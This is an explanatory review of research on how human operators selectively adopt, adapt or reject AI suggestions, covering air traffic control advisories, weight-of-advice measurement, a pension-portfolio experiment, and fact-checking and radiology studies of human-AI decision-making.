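# Selective adoption of AI suggestions: why human operators adapt machine advice instead of copying it, and what this means for human oversight

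## Accepting, rejecting and adapting a suggestion

Selective adoption means using some of a machine's suggestions, or some parts of them, and changing or leaving the rest. The machine may be a program that reads scans, a forecasting model, a writing assistant or a tool that proposes headings for aircraft. A suggestion is any answer, action or text that the machine proposes and that a person is free to use, change or ignore. The operator is the person who receives the suggestion and is responsible for the resulting action. Researchers in aviation, psychology and computer science have all studied how operators treat suggestions. They often ask whether operators accept or reject a suggestion, but much of the time operators adapt it instead.

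Suppose an air traffic controller's software warns her of a conflict, meaning that two aircraft will pass closer together than the rules allow, and suggests turning one of them 20 degrees to the right. She can accept the suggestion, or reject it, perhaps because a pilot has just told her he is about to descend. She can also turn the aircraft 15 degrees, turn the other aircraft instead, or use only the warning and work out her own solution.

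In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave heading advisories to 34 air traffic controllers in simulations in Italy and Sweden and graded each response by how much of the advisory the controller kept. "Accept" meant taking the advisory as given. "Nudge" meant turning the same aircraft in the same direction but at a different angle, for instance by 5 degrees. "Adjust" meant turning that aircraft the other way, and "change" meant moving it to a new altitude. The Swedish simulation also had a reject button, which let the controller work with the other aircraft. Turning the other aircraft therefore counts as a rejection, even though the controller has acted on the software's warning.

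### The forms that adapting takes

Adapting a suggestion means using it in changed or partial form. In the simplest version, the operator moves part of the way towards a suggested number, for example by turning 15 degrees when the screen shows 20. This version is possible only when the suggestion is a quantity, such as a heading, a price, a dose or a forecast.

Most suggestions, though, combine several claims. "Turn this aircraft 20 degrees right" implies that a conflict exists, that this aircraft should move rather than the other, that it should turn rather than climb, and that it should turn right by 20 degrees. An operator can accept one of these claims and replace the others. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, describe a NASA simulation in which software displayed suggested headings, for information only, when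 a conflict was less than three minutes away. The controller still had to resolve the conflict and could move either aircraft or both, with or without the suggested heading.

When a suggestion is text, the operator can reword it. A receptionist who gets a machine-written reply to a patient may keep the appointment and the instructions but rewrite whatever doesn't sound like the clinic. Studies of writing sometimes count this separately from plain acceptance. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), for example, reports one rate for accepted suggestions and another for modified ones.

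An operator can also use a suggestion as a starting point and change it substantially. In the NASA simulation, a second tool, the Auto-Resolver, drew a provisional new route on the controller's screen, which she could send to the aircraft unchanged or reshape first. Some of the writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people composing text with an AI system, likewise treated suggested passages as material to modify. Others treated them as the default, because the editor inserted the text automatically and keeping it required no decision. Both approaches can produce the same document, but if a writer who treats suggestions as the default stops paying attention, the suggested text stays in.

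In the last form, the operator uses the suggestion to check an answer she has already formed. For example, the controller has decided to turn an aircraft 15 degrees to the right when an advisory appears for 20. The advisory is for the same aircraft and the same direction, so she goes ahead with her own plan, a little more sure of it. A log of her actions would show only that she did not follow the advice.

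People can be selective even before they see a suggestion, by choosing whether to ask for one. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation with AI help, players called on the AI more when drafting an offer than when answering someone else's. They then adopted some suggestions, modified others and ignored feedback. In *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, Homola, Morey and colleagues found that controllers were also selective at both stages, using the Auto-Resolver on 22% of conflicts and implementing 46% of the 258 resolutions it displayed.

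One reason operators adapt a suggestion is that they have private information, meaning facts relevant to the case that the machine lacks. The pilot's remark about descending is an example. It may invalidate the part of the suggestion about which aircraft to turn without affecting the part that identifies a conflict to solve.

### The judge-advisor set-up

Most experiments on these questions borrow a design from the psychology of advice. One participant, the advisor, gives input, and another, the judge, has sole authority over the decision. In experiments on AI, the machine is the advisor and the operator is the judge.

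A typical trial has three stages, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which calls the design widely adopted in research on human-AI decisions. The participant first reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rates her confidence on a seven-point scale. She then sees the AI's prediction with a short explanation. Finally, she makes a second prediction and rates her confidence again.

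Interpreting the controller's final answer requires knowing her first. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that she turns the aircraft 15 degrees after a suggestion of 20. If her first answer was 10, she moved halfway to the suggestion. If it was 15, she didn't move, and if it was 25, she moved past the suggestion. Researchers use the term "weight of advice" for the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the suggestion that a person moves. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), it averaged 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. The second confidence rating can also show when a controller keeps her answer but feels surer of it.

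Judge-advisor experiments make everyone form an answer before seeing the advice, but operators at work often have none. A controller's software may show the warning and the solution at the same time, and a writer may see a suggested sentence before having one in mind. People who have just committed to an answer may well hold on to it more firmly than people who have not, so the experiments' results apply best to jobs where the operator judges first.

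### Loops, oversight and effort

In a human-in-the-loop system, the machine's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. (Mercer's title uses the phrase in an older sense, for a simulation with real people taking part.) In the third condition of the NASA simulation, the controller was in the loop because the Auto-Resolver's route went nowhere until she sent it. In the fourth, the software sent many routes to the aircraft by itself, within set limits. The controller supervised and could switch it off for particular aircraft, but she was not in the loop for the routes it sent by itself.

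Human oversight is a person's ability and authority to notice, correct or stop a machine's errors. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when something needs correcting. According to the paper, a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see the need and have enough control to act on it. In one of its examples, an air traffic controller may accept a recommendation, override it, modify it, check it with a pilot or a supervisor, disable the function for a while or escalate the problem to technical staff.

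Gaube and colleagues count each decision to accept or override as an act of oversight. That seems too broad if it includes a controller who accepts everything without looking. She is in the loop, since nothing happens until she clicks, but she would not notice an error. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

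Noticing takes effort and adds to cognitive load, the demand a task makes on attention and working memory. Gaube and colleagues list this load among the burdens that determine whether an intervention is feasible. It differs a lot between the controller's options. Complying may take one click. To turn the aircraft 15 degrees, she has to make sure the smaller turn still leaves enough room, and to reject the advisory outright, she has to find another solution while the aircraft keep flying.

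### Why "too much" and "too little" leave out the middle

Much of this research is framed around two well-known failures. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Researchers call the middle ground appropriate reliance, which *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) describes as the ability to tell when to rely on the AI's recommendations and when to rely on one's own expertise.

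That formulation assigns each case either to the machine or to the person. The controller who turns the suggested aircraft in the suggested direction, but by an angle she chose herself, has relied on both. Suppose the best turn was 15 degrees. Then the suggestion was right about the conflict, the aircraft and the direction, but somewhat wrong about the angle. Accepting all of it would have meant repeating the error, and rejecting all of it would have meant discarding three correct parts. We therefore can't say that she relied on it "too much" or "too little" without specifying which part we mean.

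The two failures can occur together. A controller might believe the conflict warning without checking it, then refuse the proposed turn only because a machine proposed it. She would score near the middle of a single scale from too little reliance to too much, and so look well calibrated.

The two-way choice between accepting and rejecting can still apply to a suggestion with several parts, because the suggestion can be split into yes-or-no questions (is there a conflict? is this the aircraft to move?), each of which can have a right answer about reliance. It also fits jobs that offer nothing in between, such as those where the operator must call a scan abnormal or not. It works less well for quantities, because no yes-or-no question has 15 degrees as its answer and the size of the final error matters.

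Adapting a suggestion is not good in itself. If the best turn in the illustration were 10 degrees, and the controller had already settled on 10 before she saw the advisory, moving half-way towards 20 would make her answer worse. An operator who always moves half-way towards the suggestion will take on part of every error the machine makes.

### How much, and which ones

How much of a suggestion an operator uses is a separate question from whether she uses sound suggestions more than faulty ones. The second can be measured by selectivity, which is the share of sound suggestions she uses minus the share of faulty ones. An operator who uses 60% of both has a selectivity of zero, even if her edits look thoughtful.

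An experiment on used-car prices shows that people can follow correct advice more often without overriding wrong advice more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each listing came with an AI system's assessment, and the researchers chose the listings so that this assessment was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall assessment. Another also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation for each assessment. The fuller display raised the rate at which people followed correct assessments from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it was also associated with a fall in the rate at which they overrode wrong ones, from 43.8% to 35.4%.

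The first group followed 67.8% of sound assessments and 56.2% of faulty ones, a gap of 11.6 points. The second group followed 77.4% and 64.6%, a gap of 12.8 points. The second group used the machine a good deal more, but was about as poor at telling its good output from its bad. The fall in overriding faulty assessments is less certain than the rise in following sound ones, because only a quarter of the trials had faulty assessments and the difference across all four groups in the experiment could be chance. But there is no sign of the better discrimination the researchers had hoped for.

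The share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the plain display to 66.9% with the fuller one. An increase would be expected when people rely more on a machine that is usually right, and both groups would have reached 75% by agreeing with it every time. The gain depends on the machine's accuracy. If, for illustration, the machine had been right on only a quarter of the listings and people had followed and overridden it at the same rates, about 50% of decisions would have been correct with the plain display and about 46% with the fuller one.

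Participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's assessment, so "following" here only means agreeing with it. A person who ignored the AI and judged 60% of listings correctly on her own would agree with about 60% of its sound assessments and 40% of its faulty ones, which would give her a selectivity score of 20 points. The groups can still be compared, since random assignment should have made their unaided judgement about equal, but the absolute scores don't reliably show how selectively people used the AI.

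*Beyond AI advice* (2026) deals with the problem by counting only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, then calculating how often people switched when the AI was right and how often when it was wrong. Where a dataset had no first answers, the paper used a control group that had worked without AI. If 40% of that group disagreed with the AI on a case, but only 10% of the people who saw its advice did (again, illustrative numbers), then the advice had removed about three-quarters of the potential disagreement.

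## Measuring how far a suggestion moves a person

When a suggestion is a number, researchers usually measure its effect with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats next month. A forecasting program suggests 160, and she settles on 124. Her forecast moved 24 coats toward a suggestion that was 60 coats higher, so the weight of advice is 24/60, or 0.4. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had copied the suggestion. It would be negative if she had moved away from the suggestion, for example to 90, and above 1 if she had gone past 160. Her final answer is also a weighted average of the suggestion and her first answer: 0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × 100 = 124.

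Most experiments of this kind ask people to estimate, for example, the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* explains that such tasks are convenient because they let researchers treat advice taking as a continuous variable.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). People moved 48% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested it was high quality, and 32% when it suggested low quality. The average may be slightly too high, because the pattern of results suggested that some studies with low weights were never published. Sampling error accounted for less than 1% of the variance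 in results, so 0.39 is a poor forecast for any particular job. Whether moving 39% of the way is too little depends on how good the advice is.

### What an average hides

Ten managers have an average weight of 0.4 if each has a weight of 0.4, or if four don't move, four move halfway and two copy the suggestion. If they all start at 100 coats and see a suggestion of 160, the average final answer is 124 in both cases.

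The groups would still behave very differently if the program were wrong. Suppose the right number was 100. Everyone in the first group orders 24 coats too many. In the second group, four people make no error, four order 30 too many and two order 60 too many. The average error is 24 coats in both groups, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

Real data tend to look more like the second group. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (2022), Himmelstein and Budescu credit earlier work by Soll and Larrick with noticing that weights of advice typically cluster in three places: at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. The three studies that they reanalysed all had this shape. Their model therefore splits the response into two stages. The person first declines the suggestion, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only if she compromises does she work out how far to move. The average weight is then:

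share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

For the second group of managers, that is 0.2 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4. If the average dropped to 0.3 after a change to the program, fewer people might be copying its suggestions, or the people who compromise might have become more cautious. We couldn't tell which from the average alone.

The split changed how some older results are interpreted. In one of the reanalysed studies, people estimating distances between European capitals gave little weight to suggestions close to their own answers. Himmelstein and Budescu traced this to the first stage, where people tended to decline such suggestions altogether. In another study, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from humans. That difference also arose in the first stage, because people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright. Those who compromised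 did not move noticeably further toward an algorithm's advice than toward a human's.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied the same model to 49 studies with over 100,000 observations. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

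### Who responds at all

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou et al., 2022) reports rates for the first stage. Online workers judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, and whether a person described by a few census facts earned at least $50,000. They answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other, saw advice on the same scale, and answered again. Some saw the advice next to a picture of a computer and others next to a picture of a person, but the advice was identical and came from averaging the answers of about 50 people.

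Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a person as responding to advice if they moved the slider by at least the width of its knob, 3.5% of the scale. People responded to advice labeled as AI in 52.3% of cases for paintings, 54.5% for cities and 47.5% for incomes, each about six percentage points more than for advice labeled as human. For sarcasm, they responded less often to advice labeled as AI (34.0%) than to advice labeled as human (39.8%). Participants generally thought an AI would beat the average person at the other three tasks but not at spotting sarcasm. Among those who responded, how far they moved the slider did not differ significantly between the two labels. This agrees with Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis, where the source also had more effect on whether people used the advice than on how they blended it with their own view.

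The same researchers also tested 37 dermatologists, who judged from a single photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time a trained image model produced the advice. The dermatologists changed about 30% of their answers under either label, and those with more experience responded to the advice less often.

These rates date from before chatbots were in common use, so they are better evidence for the two-stage pattern than for how often people respond to AI today. They also understate how many people took the advice into account. Someone who is already certain that a photograph shows Chicago can't move the slider any further when the advice is also Chicago, so she is counted as not responding.

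### Yes-or-no answers

The slider made it possible to calculate a weight of advice for questions with only two answers. Without it, if a participant answers "Chicago" and the advice is also "Chicago", the distance between them is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the advice is "New York", she can only stay or switch, so her weight is 0 or 1 and doesn't measure how far the advice moved her.

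For such tasks, researchers use a switching rate, as *Beyond AI advice* does. This is the share of disagreements in which the person changes her answer to match the AI's suggestion. Suppose a participant judges 100 photographs, disagrees with the AI on 30, and switches on 12 of those. Her switching rate is 40%. If the AI was right in 20 of the disagreements and she switched in 9 of them, her rate for good advice is 45%. She switched in 3 of the 10 disagreements where the AI was wrong, so her rate for bad advice is 30%.

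This count is still needed when a study uses a confidence slider, because the size of a shift in confidence doesn't show whether the decision changed. A dermatologist who goes from 45% to 55% in favour of a biopsy has moved only 10 points, but the patient now gets a biopsy, while one who goes from 60% to 95% has moved 35 points and would have done the biopsy anyway.

### When the suggestion is close to the first answer

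Even with proper quantities, the ratio can be extreme when the suggestion is near the person's first answer. Say the manager starts at 100 coats, the program suggests 102, and she finishes at 110, perhaps because she has just remembered a holiday. Her weight of advice is 10/2, or 5. If nine other managers each have a weight of 0.4, including her raises the average from 0.4 to 0.86.

Many researchers truncate these values, recording anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. The manager then counts as having copied the program, although she did not. Someone who saw 160 and moved from 100 down to 90 counts as having ignored the suggestion, although it may have put her off. Vodrahalli and colleagues set their upper limit at 5 instead of 1 so that their data could show people who became more confident than the advice.

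Truncation can also make a suggestion seem influential when it was not. If two people start at 100 and ignore a suggestion of 110, one might say 97 and the other 103 when asked again, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. Their weights are −0.3 and 0.3, which correctly average to zero. After truncation the weights are 0 and 0.3, and the average becomes 0.15.

Another remedy is to leave out suggestions that are too close to the person's initial answer. But this discards cases in which a suggestion confirms what the person already thought, and such confirmation can substantially affect her confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* argues that the usual focus on a single best guess is too narrow a view of what it means to heed advice, and proposes measuring changes in the probabilities that people assign to all possible answers.

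How much these choices matter depends on the data. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, trying different cut-offs, with and without truncation, changed the average weights by at most about 0.03. The 69 participants played city managers as part of a university course. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw advice, and then forecast again. The experimenters fixed all the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from an enterprise AI (the city's own system), a personal AI (an outside assistant) or a human expert.

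A third approach did change the results. It finds the single weight that best predicts all the final forecasts from the first forecasts and the suggestions, instead of averaging everyone's ratios equally. This fitted weight is an average in which each ratio counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the first forecast and the suggestion. For example, if a person ignores a suggestion 10 units away and moves 70 units towards one that is 100 units away, her two ratios, 0 and 0.7, average 0.35, but the fitted weight is about 0.69.

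| Advice, shown alone | Average weight of advice | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The enterprise AI ranks last by one calculation and first by the other. I would not trust either ranking, because each source appeared in only two rounds, with different tasks, and the 95% interval for the enterprise AI's fitted weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79. The more informative difference is that the fitted weights are higher overall. This means people moved a larger fraction of the way toward the advice when it was far from their first forecast, so a person's weight of advice depends partly on which suggestions they happened to get.

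Fitting also works with several suggestions at once, whereas the ordinary ratio needs a single distance to divide by. When participants saw both AIs, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their own first forecast. With a first forecast of 100 and suggestions of 160 and 140, these weights give a final forecast of about 133. When participants saw only the enterprise AI, the weight on their own forecast was also 0.35. The personal AI's weight therefore seems to have come mostly from the enterprise AI's, with the weight on participants' own judgement staying about the same, though this is uncertain because the tasks also changed.

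Later rounds allowed a rough check on how well the fitted weights describe people. In some of them, the experimenters made the enterprise AI's error equal and opposite to the personal AI's, so averaging their two numbers would have given the exact answer. Participants still missed by 24.9 units on average, largely because they held on to part of their own first forecast. The weights from the earlier rounds predicted this average miss fairly well, at 22.2 units, but they predicted individual forecasts poorly, with an average error of about 30 units.

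All these figures leave out suggestions that people never saw. In another part of the experiment, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. When the code had four characters and the limit was ten seconds, they got the advice in 50.7% of rounds. With a ten-character code and eight seconds, they tried in 42.0% of rounds and got it in 19.6%. Twenty of the 69 participants got no advice in the ten rounds that required a code. Entering a weight of zero for every round without advice would treat people who typed too slowly the same as people who didn't want the suggestion.

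### What the first answer does

Every calculation so far depends on a first answer, which operators at work often don't have. Asking for one may lower the weight of advice, if people hold on to what they have just said, but other features of the set-up could raise it. Rebholz and Hütter (2022) note in *The advice less taken* that participants in traditional studies know in advance that they will be able to use advice, so they may put less work into a first answer they expect to revise. Being asked the same question twice may also feel like a hint that the first answer was wrong. The city-manager game gave people a reason to try the first time by making the first forecast worth 25% of each round's score, but they may still have held on to that forecast or taken the second question as a hint.

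Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built a statistical model that infers how people rely on an AI without asking them for a first answer. A simpler method, which in principle doesn't need a first answer either, is to randomly assign people to two groups, give each group a different suggestion, and compare their average final answers. If suggestions of 160 and 100 lead to average final answers of 130 and 106, a difference of 60 between the suggestions has produced a difference of 24 between the answers, or 40% as much.

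### The pension-portfolio experiment

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, used both methods on the same people. They recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55, all with workplace pensions in which they bear the investment risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. Participants then saw their allocation next to one that an AI system had produced from the same table, and entered a final allocation. They received a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won based on a simulation of how their chosen portfolio would perform until they were 60, so they had a reason to care about both return and risk.

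Participants saw one of two suggestions, chosen at random and shown as a fixed list of percentages. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, put half the money into two of the riskier products. The conservative one, from GPT-4o, put 40% into the two safest. Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the suggestion. They all knew that an AI had made it, but not which model. The experiment took place in spring 2024, and far more capable models have since appeared, though participants saw only this fixed text.

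Of the 400 participants, 77 left their allocation unchanged. Among the 323 who changed it, 95% moved towards the suggestion. Choi and colleagues calculated a weight of advice from eleven percentages by drawing a line from each person's first portfolio to the suggested one and measuring how far along it the person moved. The average weight was 0.51 among those who revised, and 0.41 when the other 77 were counted as zeros.

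A weight of 0.5 can describe quite different behaviour here. Suppose there are only three products, A, B and C, and a woman has 60% of her money in A and 40% in B. The suggestion is to move all 40% from B to C. If she moves half of it, she makes half of each suggested change and her weight is 0.5. Her weight is also 0.5 if she puts the full 40% into C but takes it from A because she likes B. She has then accepted one part of the suggestion completely and rejected another.

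The real participants made many changes that the suggestion hadn't called for. On average, these accounted for close to half of a revision's size, which the researchers measured as its squared length. The plain distance between people's portfolios and the suggested ones therefore shrank by only 21%, much less than one would expect from the weights of advice.

To compare the groups, the researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where the conservative suggestion was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. After they adjusted for where people had started, the two groups finished 0.368 apart (95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433). So about 37% of the difference between the suggestions reached the final portfolios, a share that Choi and colleagues call the pass-through.

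The three figures differ because they cover different people or use different distances. The 0.51 covers only people who changed something, while the 0.41 covers everyone. Both measure each person's change relative to her own starting distance from the suggestion, so a small change by someone who started nearby can count as much as a large change by someone who started far away. The pass-through uses the distance between the two suggestions for everyone.

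It is also the only one of the three figures that separates the effect of a suggestion's content from the effect of being asked twice. Some people would probably have changed their portfolios on a second try without any advice, and some of those changes would have happened to be in the suggested direction. Such changes would raise the weight of advice even though the suggestion didn't cause them, but they should largely cancel out in a comparison between two groups who both had a second try. The two suggestions also lay in broadly similar directions from most people's first portfolios, so a move towards one was often partly a move towards the other.

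Some features of the suggestions passed through more than others. About 39% of the difference in expected return reached the final portfolios, compared with 34% of the difference in volatility and 28% of the difference in the number of products. The pass-through was 41% with the written rationale and 32% without it, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

After the final allocation, participants compared their first portfolio with the AI's. Twenty-seven percent believed that their own had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the suggestion, compared with 26% for the others. Overconfidence may have kept them from moving further. But the question came last, so some of them may have decided that their first portfolio was better only after choosing to stay close to it.

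## How people combine a suggestion with their own judgement

On average, people move their estimate about 40% of the way towards a suggestion. Whether they should move further depends on how accurate the suggestion is compared with their own estimate, and on whether the two tend to be wrong in the same way.

### The weight that minimises error

Take the shop manager who forecasts coat sales with the help of a program. Suppose that neither is biased, meaning that over many months their errors average out to zero. Single forecasts still miss. The spread of a forecaster's errors, measured by their standard deviation, describes the size of a typical miss, and the variance is the square of the spread. If the manager gives the suggestion a weight of w and her own forecast a weight of 1 − w, and if her errors are unrelated to the program's, the variance of her final errors is:

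(1 − w)² × human variance + w² × machine variance

A higher w lets in less of her own error and more of the program's. The sum is smallest where a tiny increase in w would add as much machine error as it removed human error, which happens when w × machine variance equals (1 − w) × human variance. Solving for w gives:

w = human variance / (human variance + machine variance)

Two equally accurate forecasts should therefore get equal weight. Suppose the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 20 coats and the program's have a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight for the program's forecast is 400/500, or 0.8, and the combined forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 8.9 coats. The combination is more accurate than the program alone, even though the manager is much less accurate than the program, because her errors partly cancel the program's.

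If she gave the program's forecast the common weight of 0.4, her spread would be 12.6 coats. An employer who compared her forecasts before and after the program arrived would see a large improvement, from 20 to 12.6. But her forecasts would have been even better if she had copied the program every time. In this example, only weights between 0.6 and 1 give a smaller spread than copying.

A weight of 0.4 would be exactly right if the program's spread were about 22% larger than hers. The average weight of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found therefore doesn't by itself show a mistake.

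### When both make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated. That is unlikely if the manager and the program both start from last year's sales, since an odd winter will mislead both of them. With related errors, the best weight becomes:

w = (human variance − covariance) / (human variance + machine variance − 2 × covariance)

The covariance is the correlation between the errors multiplied by both spreads. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.5 × 20 × 10, or 100. The best weight is then (400 − 100) / (400 + 100 − 200), which is 1, so the manager should copy the program.

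| Weight on the suggestion | Spread if errors are unrelated | Spread at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | 12.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 (copy it) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At this correlation, the manager's error amounts to the program's error plus an unrelated error of her own. Her forecast can't correct the program's, so mixing it in only adds noise. At a higher correlation, the formula would give a weight above 1, which means moving past the suggestion and away from her own forecast, but few operators could know the correlation well enough to do that.

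An operator's forecast can be useful even if it is poor, as long as its errors have different causes from the program's. A manager with a spread of 30 coats and errors unrelated to the program's could combine the two forecasts, with a weight of 0.9 on the program's, and reduce the spread from the program's 10 to 9.5. The manager with a spread of 20 and a correlation of 0.5 can't improve on the program, although she forecasts better than the first manager.

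### Why people stop short

An operator isn't told the variance of her own estimate or of the program's, so she has to judge both, and she knows much more about the basis for her own. She expects to sell 100 coats because the autumn was mild and a competitor has opened across the road. The program gives her only the number 160. Even a modest person might keep to 100, because she can list evidence for it and none for 160.

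She may also overrate the precision of her own forecast. This has the same effect on her final answer as underrating the program, because the best weight depends only on the ratio of the two variances. If the true spreads are 20 coats for her and 10 for the program, a manager who gives the program's forecast a weight of 0.4 is acting as if her own spread were about 8, or as if the program's were about 24. Evidence of the program's past accuracy would help a manager who underrates the program, but one who overrates herself needs to see her own record.

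*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tried to separate the two explanations with a fact-checking experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia pages. They gave the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web first. The screen also showed a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading AI model, working without internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a chance of a further $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities.

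People who saw the AI's probability for each statement classified 73.5% of statements correctly, and copying the AI every time would have given 73.3%. The totals are close because people did much better than copying on some statements and worse on others. Where the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while copying would have been no better than chance. Where it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by copying, so they must have given the AI's probability too little weight relative to their own view.

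To find out why, the researchers needed to know what people could work out without help. In September 2024, they ran a second stage in which new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. In one arrangement, participants learned only that about 65% of all the statements were true. The researchers used these answers to estimate how good people's own evidence was, and then how heavily people weighed it when they also saw the AI's probability.

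Participants gave far too much weight to their own evidence and slightly too little to the AI's. In the researchers' model, correcting only their overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting only their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1 points. An ideal reasoner with the same evidence would be 2.2 points more accurate than the participants.

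The raw answers also suggest overconfidence. First-stage participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. But the exact split between the two explanations is less certain than the finding that people did worse than they would have by copying, because the split comes from an analysis that was not preregistered and that assumes all participants combined evidence by the same rule.

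### Less effort when the AI looks sure

How much weight a person should give a suggestion also depends on how good her own estimate is, and a suggestion can make that estimate worse by giving her a reason to stop looking. First-stage participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. Some of that gap may be because statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people.

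The second stage gives a cleaner comparison because the same participants judged some randomly drawn statements with the AI's probability and others without it. Showing the probability cut the average time from about 48 seconds to 45. Participants also reported using an outside source for 63% of statements when they saw the probability, compared with 69% when they didn't. They saved time mostly when the AI's probability was near one end of the scale. They saved seven seconds when it was above 75%, but only one second when it was between 25% and 75%.

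The lost effort had little effect on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's own evidence, taken alone, would have led to the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often because of it. The loss was 2.7 points for statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. A wrong suggestion would be hard to catch in these cases, because the participant would have to find evidence for a statement that the AI had marked as probably false.

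### Dividing the cases

The researchers then worked out how to divide the statements between people and the AI. For each AI probability, they compared how often people who saw it were right with how often copying the AI would be right. At 80%, for instance, copying is right 80% of the time. Copying was right more often when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, so their policy lets the AI decide those statements. People decide the rest after seeing the AI's probability.

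The researchers also considered showing a less informative probability to make people work harder. For example, people might see 50% for a mixture of statements with AI probabilities of 30% and 70%. This would help only if people were right more often when shown 50% than they were on average when shown 30% and 70%, and they were not. The calculation assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption held up fairly well in the second stage, where accuracy under the four new arrangements came within 1.6 percentage points of the researchers' predictions.

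| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People, told only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, shown one of three coarse probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; people otherwise, without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident; people otherwise, with its probability | 74.9% |

The last two rows differ by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI decided the statements it was confident about, and on most of the others its number was close to 50%, so it added little to people's own evidence. Nearly all the benefit came from having the better judge, AI or person, decide each statement. However, nobody looks at the statements the AI decides, which is a drawback if people are there for more than accuracy.

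In an August 2026 revision, the researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. Sol classified 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with Sol's probability on the screen, the predicted accuracy is 83.0%, so their habit of overriding confident assessments would reduce accuracy more with a better model. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o. Sol's accuracy is probably somewhat understated, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

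### Radiologists and the shared X-ray

Fact-checkers recruited online are amateurs, and professionals might know their own limits better. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw an AI's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. For each abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

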